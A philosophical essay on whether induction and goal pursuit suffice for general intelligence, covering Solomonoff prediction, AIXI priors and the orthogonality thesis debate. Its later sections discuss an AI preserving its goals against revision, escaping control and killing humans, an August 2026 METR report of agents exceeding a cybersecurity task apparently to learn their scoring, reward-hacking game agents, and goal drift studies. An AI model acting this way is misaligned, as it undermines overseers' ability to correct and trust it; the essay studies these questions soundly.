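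The toy mixture of "always 1", "fair coin" and "alternate, starting with 1" does learn this sequence, but it fails to learn another. The mixture initially assigns 1 a probability of 0.857, so Putnam's procedure writes a 0. This eliminates "always 1" and "alternate", leaving only "fair coin". Since "fair coin" assigns 1 a probability of 0.5 every time, the procedure writes only 1s from then on. The mixture never learns the resulting sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, ... One could add the hypothesis "a 0 and then always 1", but the enlarged mixture would fail to learn some other sequence.

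The pattern that defeats a more sophisticated predictor may be far from trivial. Putnam's procedure runs the predictor at every step, so its program contains the predictor's entire program. The most obvious way to encounter such a sequence is to play a guessing game against an opponent who has a copy of the predictor and always does the opposite of what it predicts.

### Solomonoff's escape and its failure

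Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's proof it can't be computable. Sterkenburg (2018) asks in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* whether the predictor might still count as a universal learning machine in some weaker sense.

A program can still approximate Solomonoff's measure M(x) from below, with estimates that never fall. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by considering all the measures that a program can approximate in this way. Putnam's procedure doesn't work against these measures, because it has to establish whether a probability is above 0.5 before it writes the next digit. If the estimate is 0.49 and may still rise, the procedure could wait forever.

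This class of measures can therefore contain a best member, and M is one. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any other measure in the class by at most a fixed number of bits. If the class included every possible learning machine, M would succeed whenever any learning machine did. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction will work, but tried to show that it will work if anything does.

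The escape fails because a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which may go up or down as the estimates of its two parts rise. Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate these predictions from below:

1. Suppose that some program could.
2. Use it to examine longer and longer runs of 1s, until it shows that after some run, another 1 has a probability above 0.5. This must happen eventually, because Solomonoff's predictor learns the sequence that consists only of 1s.
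3. Write that run of 1s, followed by a 0.
4. Do the same for a further run of 1s after the 0, and continue in this way forever.

The result is a computable sequence in which infinitely many 0s appear where the predictor had predicted a 1. The predictor would then fail to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, so no such program exists.

A program can still compute the predictions "in the limit", meaning that its estimates eventually settle on the right value. The estimates may rise and fall on the way, and there is no general method for telling when they have settled. Putnam's argument still works if the definition of a learning machine is broadened to include everything computable in this sense, so the broader class has no best member either.

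Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that anyone who wants to act on a prediction must stop calculating at some point and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail to predict some computable pattern. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the inductivist must either use computable approximations, which do not always converge on the same predictions, or keep the uncomputable ideal, which cannot guide any person or machine.

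### Whether compression justifies simplicity

Inductivists sometimes present Solomonoff's theorem as a proof of Occam's razor. His predictor favours hypotheses with short programs, and it is reliable, so it seems to follow that favouring simple hypotheses is reliable. In Glass Bead, Negarestani reports Sterkenburg's objection that this argument is circular:

1. The predictors that favour short programs are the same as the predictors that mix all "effective" hypotheses, which roughly means computable ones.
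2. Such a mixture is reliable if the true hypothesis is effective.
3. So the argument shows only that predictors that assume an effective world are reliable in an effective world.

In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg asks what simplicity adds to explaining why the predictor is reliable. It is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in the class, so a mixture that gave "grue" a thousand times the weight of "green" would also converge eventually. Every predictor also favours simplicity in some language, because one can always invent a language that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the predictor considers most probable. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff's approach, agree that "simplicity" on its own can describe any preference.

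This objection is convincing about the theorem. Solomonoff did not prove that the world is simple, or that simple theories are more likely to be true. But the assumption that the world is computable is much weaker than the assumptions scientists usually make, and it could well be true. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature, as far as he knew, did not have to obey the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Nobody has proved that it must, but a predictor would not need such a proof to succeed.

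Negarestani wants to keep simplicity as a practical tool. In some contexts a false theory is simpler than the true one, so an intelligent being has to judge when simplicity is a good guide. He would therefore define general intelligence by the selective use of compression. This may describe scientists better than a single formula does, but a machine might also learn from its successes and failures when to use compression.

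### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

A prior is the set of weights a learner gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the correct answer after each prediction, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the agent AIXI may therefore never recover from a bad prior.

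Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. In that case, the prior gives a weight of 99% to the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but that the agent will never receive another reward if it does anything else. It shares the remaining 1% among all computable environments in the usual way.

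While AIXI does nothing, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of the mixture, so the evidence never reduces its weight. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, any action has an expected reward of at most 0.01. If doing nothing has an expected reward above 0.01, AIXI will do nothing, however much it could gain by acting.

This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it meets Solomonoff's requirement. The universal computer that produces it needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter also give an example in which AIXI has to predict binary digits. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a method that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

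They construct another prior for an agent with a fixed lifespan. It scrambles the effects of the agent's actions so thoroughly that every action has the same expected reward. AIXI then has no reason to prefer any action to any other.

These examples also affect Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI is certain to get the highest score only if it and the measure use the same universal computer. If the computers differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI was also known to be "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property, because for each agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence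 that depends on the choice of computer.

One remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an exploring agent whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible, whichever universal computer it uses. But the agent has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it can meet that standard of performance by entering a trap from which no action leads to much reward.

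Later work on universal AI accepts these limits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) claims only that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, not that AIXI does best in each environment.

This is a serious problem for the idea that induction and a goal fully specify an intelligent agent, because the prior can matter more than either. It does not show that an agent with a sensible prior would fail. A person who firmly believed that leaving the house would lead to eternal damnation might also stay home for life and never find out she was wrong.

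### The no-free-lunch theorems

The need for a prior is quite general. The "no-free-lunch" theorems of machine learning, due mainly to David Wolpert, imply that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories, such as tasty, tasty, not tasty, and 128 possible methods of guessing, including "always guess tasty" and "guess the opposite of yesterday".

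Each of the 128 methods predicts all three days correctly in exactly one history and gets all three wrong in another. It makes one mistake in three histories and two mistakes in the remaining three. If the histories are equally probable, every method is right half the time on average, so methods that learn from the past do no better than methods that ignore it.

But treating all histories as equally probable means assuming that the past contains no information about the future, which makes learning useless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They accept a weaker conclusion that does not need it: for every method that uses only data, there are situations in which it does badly and some other method does well. Such a method must therefore have an inductive bias.

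Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning the right bias from experience is another learning problem, which itself requires a bias. They illustrate this with a simplified model of evolution, based on their example of the numbers from 0 to 18. Each creature in a very large population computes some function, and only those that leave the day's number unchanged survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population started with the same number of creatures for each possible function, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Evolution can learn the pattern only if some functions were more common from the start. They think real chemistry meets this condition, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

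### Whether other kinds of inference would help

Putnam thought his argument counted against Carnap's approach in particular. He found it absurd that a fixed rule could go from observations to predictions without theories, since science could then "be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He preferred the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists propose a list of hypotheses, deduce predictions from them and reject those whose predictions fail. At any time, they accept the first hypothesis on the list that fits all the data so far. If they ever propose the true hypothesis, they will eventually accept it and never give it up.

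Sterkenburg replies that whether the hypothetico-deductive method escapes Putnam's proof depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a computable procedure proposes them, the procedure and the method form a single computable predictor, and the proof applies to it. If they come from a source outside the method, such as scientists' imagination, the method can escape the proof. But a Bayesian learner, which assigns weights to hypotheses and updates them on the evidence, could use the same source, so the hypothetico-deductive method has no advantage over induction in this respect.

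The same reply applies to Negarestani's proposal to combine induction with deduction, abduction and a grasp of meaning. Putnam's proof doesn't depend on how a method arrives at its probabilities. It applies even to a computer that reasons abductively and deductively and understands every word it uses, as long as the computer follows a program. Negarestani could answer that a mind belongs to a community and gets new hypotheses from other speakers. But if the other speakers are computers too, the whole community is a computable system, and there is some computable pattern it will fail to learn.

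Only a source of hypotheses that no computer could reproduce would make a difference. Putnam's method may rely on such a source if human creativity is not computable, but claiming that it isn't would be a version of Penrose's position. Negarestani can't accept that position without giving up his view that an artificial system could have all the abilities that general intelligence requires.

People are not universal learners either. A person has a limited memory and a limited life, so some computable patterns are too complicated for her to learn. Even a short program can produce digits that look random to everyone who doesn't know the program. If a computer could simulate a person exactly, it could beat her at a guessing game by always doing the opposite of what she expected. Putnam's claim that scientists would eventually discover any computable pattern is therefore an idealisation.

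Putnam's theorem does not show that AGI, or even a purely inductive AGI, is impossible, because an AGI needs only the range of abilities that people have. The theorem does rule out what Negarestani calls an "omnipotent omniscient inductive superintelligence", if "omniscient" means able to learn everything computable. But a machine that could not learn some patterns could still be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

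Some of the results even leave room for unlimited improvement, because they imply that there is always a cleverer learning machine. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe theorems by the philosopher Gordon Belot showing that for each computable method of prediction, there is another that does well wherever the first does and in some further situations too.

### The inductivists' replies

One reply is to give up on doing well in every possible world and aim to do almost as well as the best of a set of competing predictors. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to 1,000 predictors. On any sequence, its total loss is at most log₂(1,000) bits (about 10) more than that of the best predictor. This holds even if an opponent chooses the sequence to make the mixture fail. The mixture is also computable if the predictors are.

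This gives the inductivist a guarantee that does not depend on the future resembling the past, but it covers only relative performance. If all 1,000 predictors are bad, the mixture may be bad too. Someone also has to choose the predictors.

Another reply is that machines need only a prior that suits the actual world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, which fits the inductive biases of neural networks. Incompressible sequences, for example, are rare among the data people care about. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) provides some evidence of these biases by showing that a network with random parameters is much more likely to compute a function that a standard compression program can describe briefly than one that it can't.

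Sterkenburg finds this interesting but denies that it makes the network an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor in any useful sense. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal computer and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. He thinks it is more helpful to investigate what bias a network has and what kinds of data that bias suits. This seems the better way to put the inductivists' point, since a network can learn well without any connection to a universal method.

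Ebtekar and colleagues offer the most ambitious recent reply. They give up the search for an absolute standard of simplicity and favour programs that are "accessible", which means short for someone with a given stock of information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of *Hamlet*" are enough for someone who has a copy. They therefore give Solomonoff's predictor access to all the information its user already has, including every known programming language. Their main theorem compares it with any rival predictor:

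L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + c

Here x is the data, q is the information available at the start, and p is the rival's program. L is the total loss, in bits, of either Solomonoff's predictor M^q or the rival μ_p, and c is a constant. I^q(p : x) is the number of bits that p would save someone who already had q in describing x. A rival can therefore beat Solomonoff's predictor by a large margin only if its program already contains information about the data. For instance, a program that lists next week's lottery numbers would win easily, but no one has a way to write it before the draw.

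This approach resembles Goodman's own answer to the problem of grue. He thought that we prefer "green" because of its history in our language. Here, "green" has a shorter description because the available information includes that language. The approach explains how a learner's starting point can be reasonable without being perfectly neutral. It doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because all the accessible predictors might start to fail tomorrow.

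The theorem also does not account for how much computation prediction requires. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that their predictor is uncomputable, and remark that with unlimited computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer. They leave the trade-off between learning from little data and computing quickly to other work.

Some of that work tries to make universal agents more practical. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes an agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring, instead of first modelling the whole environment, as AIXI does. The agent still needs a class of predictors and a prior over them. Other researchers have trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated, time-limited programs to teach them to predict many kinds of computable sequence. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that with the right algorithms, more computing power and data would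 keep raising a machine's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, although existing approximations of AIXI are impractical.

Whether induction is enough for AGI therefore depends on how well a machine with limited time can find good hypotheses. The impossibility theorems do not answer this, since they apply to every computable learner, and neither does Solomonoff's theorem, since his predictor considers every program at once. Adams and Leverrier hypothesized Neptune without checking every possible solar system. If training can give a predictor a similar ability, it will have learned to do what philosophers call abduction, and an inductivist could say that induction had produced it. Negarestani could reply that the machine now uses two kinds of inference, but she and the inductivist would no longer disagree about whether a machine that started as a predictor could become generally intelligent.

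## Whether pursuing goals can be separated from reflecting on them

On a thin concept of rationality, a reasoner takes its goals as given, but people sometimes question theirs. A lawyer who has spent ten years trying to become a partner in her firm may ask herself whether the partnership was worth wanting, and resign. If any mind as capable as hers would also question its goals and sometimes give them up, a reasoner that takes its goals as given could not become an AGI without starting to do the same.

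### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) denied that intelligence and goals are connected in this way. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that either can vary without the other, like positions along the two axes of a graph. A superintelligence might therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

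The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations are possible. It doesn't imply that they are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want.

Bostrom says he needs a thin notion of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone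 when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be brilliant at planning around it.

Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, though he thought "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for its subject. He thought an agent like AIXI, his theoretical example, could have essentially any goal. AIXI searches for whatever brings reward, so changing what the reward depends on changes what it pursues, and the rest of the design can stay the same.

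### Müller and Cannon's objection

The thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

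They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control relies on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which would produce a machine with general intelligence, far exceeding people in virtually all domains. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If these two kinds of intelligence are different, the conclusion does not follow.

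Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout could repair the argument, and Müller and Cannon try both meanings. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds. For example, someone raised to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing. A machine that exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to ask this too, so the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful.

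On another reading, both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, and they are harmless because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To escape human control, a program would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, a term they take from the frame problem, and consider it a feature of general intelligence.

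"Thick and Thin Concepts of Rationality and the Possibility of Artificial General Intelligence" illustrates the difference between pursuing goals and reflecting on them with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem remains roughly "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

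Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. Believers in the standard argument suppose that some thoughts are open to it and others are not. These are some of the fourteen on their list:

| Supposedly open to the program | Supposedly closed to it |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
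| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world may make others suffer and violate their rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

They find the line between the two columns arbitrary. If the program can work out that its power supply is relevant to Go, they ask, why would it not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant?

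The line between the two columns is less arbitrary than it looks. The general gives up a battle to win the war, without asking whether the war is worth winning. She revises only an instrumental goal, which Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to do all the time. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, giving up one goal for another she already has, the child's enjoyment. A program whose only final goal is to win at Go has no other final goal to weigh against it. The thoughts in the left-hand column all help it to win, unlike those on the right.

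### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, starts from four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, all of which Müller and Cannon had found implausible:

- **It is unable to reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can.
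- **It is able to reflect on them but doesn't.** It would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design.
- **It reflects on its final goal but never revises it.** Häggström thinks this is nearly right.
- **It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.** He rules this out too, because an AI's goal simply is whatever it acts to achieve.

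His argument for the third possibility depends on the standard the machine would use to compare goals. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge both options by how many paperclips they would lead to, and keeping its current goal would nearly always lead to more. Bostrom had called this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future.

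There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Giving up the goal would now lead to more paperclips than keeping it, so the maximiser rewrites itself. Bostrom lists less dramatic cases, such as an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

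Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, count such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases don't refute the weak version, which claims only that for nearly every combination, there is some environment in which it is possible.

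So an agent could reflect on its goals and still keep them. But the lawyer is doing something different when she asks whether the partnership was worth wanting, since she isn't asking whether resigning would help her become a partner. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised this objection with Häggström, asking why the maximiser couldn't judge paperclips by some more fundamental standard of value. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier by that standard. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a simple, stable final goal.

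Häggström answers the question about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing between a machine's ability to consider a thought and its ability to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider everything on the list, but intelligence also makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. According to Häggström, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false for the Go program, because "negative utility" there means fewer wins, and the number of wins stays the same.

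This part of the reply changes the subject, because Müller and Cannon weren't talking about wins at Go. Häggström's reply is stronger when he gives the thought its usual meaning. If the thought is about suffering, for example, the program can agree that killing everyone would greatly reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent than a paperclip maximiser. The closest human approximation to the maximiser's dedication he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many people would say the addict's reason has clearly failed.

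### Humean and Kantian answers

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that many philosophers of practical reason think coordinating means and ends is part of practical rationality. Humeans think practical rationality involves nothing more. On their view, an addict can use reason to see that he is ruining his health and that he also wants to be a good son, but he can criticise a desire only by appeal to another desire. Kantians think a rational agent can also recognise that some ends are contrary to reason, whatever else it wants, and act on that recognition.

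Hutter agrees with Hume. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write that an AGI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". They add that good goals will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter.

Hume also held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. This would support the orthogonality thesis, since a machine could then believe every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a superintelligence might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might lack the faculty needed to form them. A Kantian can therefore accept the thesis and say that the paperclip maximiser is highly intelligent but not fully rational. To reject the thesis, she has to show that a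 sufficiently intelligent system would also be rational in the thicker sense.

Häggström says that would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them must act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but admits that most of his argument would fail if it were true.

Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a moral superintelligence might turn our bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the probability of a catastrophe but not to zero, and he puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

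*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues that even the last part of the Tall Order would be no protection. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. The standard objection is the amoralist, perhaps a psychopath, who could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about doing right. Internalists accept that such people exist but say that they use moral words without making genuine moral judgements. Internalists could say the same of a superintelligence that explained why killing is wrong and then killed everyone.

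This is convincing, and it resembles Searle's treatment of the Chinese room. In both cases, philosophers may refuse to apply a thick description ("understands" or "judges") to a system, but their refusal does not change how the system behaves.

Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral sensitivity and other kinds of learning may develop together, so that engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. Railton cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as part of his evidence. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Some systems trained to play video games learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, and became very good at it. But Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce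 the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. Railton's suggestion seems to me the most promising objection to the thesis, because it could be true whether or not there are objective moral truths.

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance will make AI systems safer and more moral. History gives the idea some appeal. In a summary of the 2024 paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. But scientists share their instincts and much of their upbringing with other people, so a link between intelligence and decency in humans may not carry over to machines.

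*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that intelligence produced by evolution is "inherently value-laden" because an organism's needs determine what it learns. This is true of organisms, but it doesn't restrict which values an intelligent system can have. A paperclip maximiser would also learn mainly what its goal required, such as the properties of steel.

### Whether a general thin reasoner is already thick

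A program that can turn its attention from the Go board to its power supply must recognise what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation, notice that its picture of the problem leaves something out, and drop plans that no longer make sense. Dreyfus thought that only beings with something like our bodies and needs could recognise what is relevant in such situations. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a sufficiently general thin reasoner acquires much of what a thick concept demands. To succeed at its task, it must respond to reasons about its beliefs and its choice of means.

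An AGI can do what people can do, so it must be able to ask whether its final goal is worthwhile, but it might not care about the answer. "Thick" rationality therefore covers two separable requirements: flexible judgement about the situation and a willingness to let reasons change one's ends. Generality brings the first, but no one has shown that it brings the second.

Some writers would include a willingness to question goals in the definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes counting the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and expresses hope for machines that could dissent from the goals people give them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps a thin definition of intelligence and calls the questioning of goals "wisdom". It argues that wisdom can't simply be more intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then be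 false. This argument won't persuade someone who already rejects the thesis. Either word would do, since the open question is whether a machine that gets better at pursuing goals also gets better at questioning them, and vice versa.

Häggström's argument for stable goals works only if the agent has a definite final goal. Bostrom notes that people often let their values drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what their values are. An agent like that can't settle a question about its goals the way a paperclip maximizer can, by calculating which choice would produce more paperclips. The lawyer has to work out what she wanted from a career, and what she wants may change in the process. A machine that learned its goals from human writing, rather than getting them from a formula, might well be in her position, and would then find it hard to separate thinking about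 means from thinking about ends.

Which goals an agent would reach through such reflection is a separate question. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an agent's changing goals can be pictured as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one point if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There may also be several possible endpoints, in which case two equally thoughtful machines that started with different goals would end up with different ones. Negarestani's general intelligence has to be able to weigh values, but this doesn't guarantee that it would arrive at good ones.

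This also weakens the charge of equivocation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more cautious version of the thesis, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The argument for existential risk needs only this version, which can be true of general intelligence as well. To refute it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably leads to goals that are safe for people. Other steps in the argument may still fail, and the same paper finds no satisfactory general proof that agents with most final goals would seek power.

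### Whether current models revise their goals

Language models readily generate statements that they have reconsidered something. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested whether anything changes when they make such statements. Six models from 2024 and 2025 started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). Each could write itself a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. In some runs, the model's task was to create a better version of itself by any standard it chose.

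Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred among all six models' stated values and lasted through up to a hundred revisions. Either goal-content integrity or mere habit would produce this persistence. In its longest run, GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt until Stroganov stopped the experiment at version 101. It called one revision a "remarkable evolution", although it had mainly replaced some adjectives and section labels.

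Stroganov then generated answers to the same questions under old and new prompts and had a model judge them blind. For GPT-4o, the judge found no reliable difference in any of 20 comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.5, which rejected 72% of its own drafts, the new prompt won seven of ten comparisons and lost one. Most of those wins came from the first prompt it wrote. GPT-5.1's new prompts lost more than twice as often as they won. The test measured the quality of answers, not the models' goals, so it shows only that a model can describe a transformation at length when hardly anything has changed.

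Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for a gap between language models' stated values and their actions. They asked four models which of ten broad values, such as security or achievement, the models would encourage when advising someone with a dilemma. They then asked for the advice, either immediately or after written reasoning. The match between stated values and advice scored between 0.40 and 0.50, on a scale where random labels would score about 0.3 and a perfect match 1. Written reasoning lowered the score for three models (GPT-4o fell from 0.45 to 0.42) and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

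GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. This makes it more likely that the reasoning failed to guide the action. A low score could in principle also come from real reflection, since a model that changed its mind while reasoning would depart from the values it had stated earlier.

Models can also abandon a goal without reconsidering it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while other messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. All but the weakest model kept to the goal for 30 rounds. But when these models took over from the weakest one after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction.

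In another test, the researchers replaced the goal halfway through. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one. Reasoning helped it notice which goal it had been given, but that is different from judging whether the goal was good. A model can also drift from its goal during a long task without changing its mind about it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens: the goal disappears from what the model is currently reading, or it is still there but the model loses track of what it refers to.

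METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had gone far beyond their assigned task, apparently to learn how the evaluators would score them. The agents had widened the frame as AlphaGo+++ does when it thinks of bribing its opponent, and apparently for the same reason, to do well at the task.

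## What AI systems of 2026 show about the two concepts

In the first stage of their training, called pretraining, the leading AI systems of 2026 learned to predict the next token of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is an exam question, the model may answer it or add more questions.

Engineers then train the model on examples of helpful answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. In one common method, it attempts the same problem several times, and the training procedure compares each reward with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer and earn 1 each, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The procedure makes every token in the successful attempts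 a little more likely and every token in the failures a little less likely, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, the model develops habits that tend to earn rewards, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake.

Finally, engineers connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, a separate program carries it out, and the result appears in the text that the model reads next. The tool may be a search engine, a calculator, or a checker such as Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. A checker can supply the rewards in training and catch the model's mistakes afterwards.

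Both the inductivists and Negarestani can claim support from these systems, the inductivists from how they learn and Negarestani from how they work once trained. Almost all their learning is inductive. Pretraining generalises from old texts to new ones, and reinforcement learning generalises from attempts that earned rewards to attempts that probably will. Together they come very close to the inductivists' recipe of induction combined with the pursuit of goals. But a trained system does more than project frequencies. It reasons abductively when it reads an error message and proposes a bug that would explain it, and deductively when it writes a proof.

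The checkers are an exception. People wrote Lean's rules of inference, so no model had to learn them from examples. Measuring how much the checkers help would require comparing a model trained with them to an otherwise identical model trained without them.

### Consistent preferences and accurate probabilities

On a thin concept, a rational agent must have consistent preferences, because otherwise no set of utilities can represent them. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, A would need a higher utility than itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such inconsistencies by having language models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then searched for utilities that would account for the choices. Larger models were more consistent, and their treatment of gambles was closer to what expected utility theory requires. *Utility Engineering* concludes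 that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems".

Elster's thin theory requires only consistency, so this is evidence that large models come close to satisfying it. The origin of a preference doesn't matter on a thin concept, so this holds even if the models are just reproducing opinions from their training text. Origin does matter on Elster's broad theory, which requires desires to be the agent's own, and the experiment provides no evidence about that. Consistent answers also don't guarantee consistent behaviour, as Rakshit and colleagues' comparison of stated values with advice showed.

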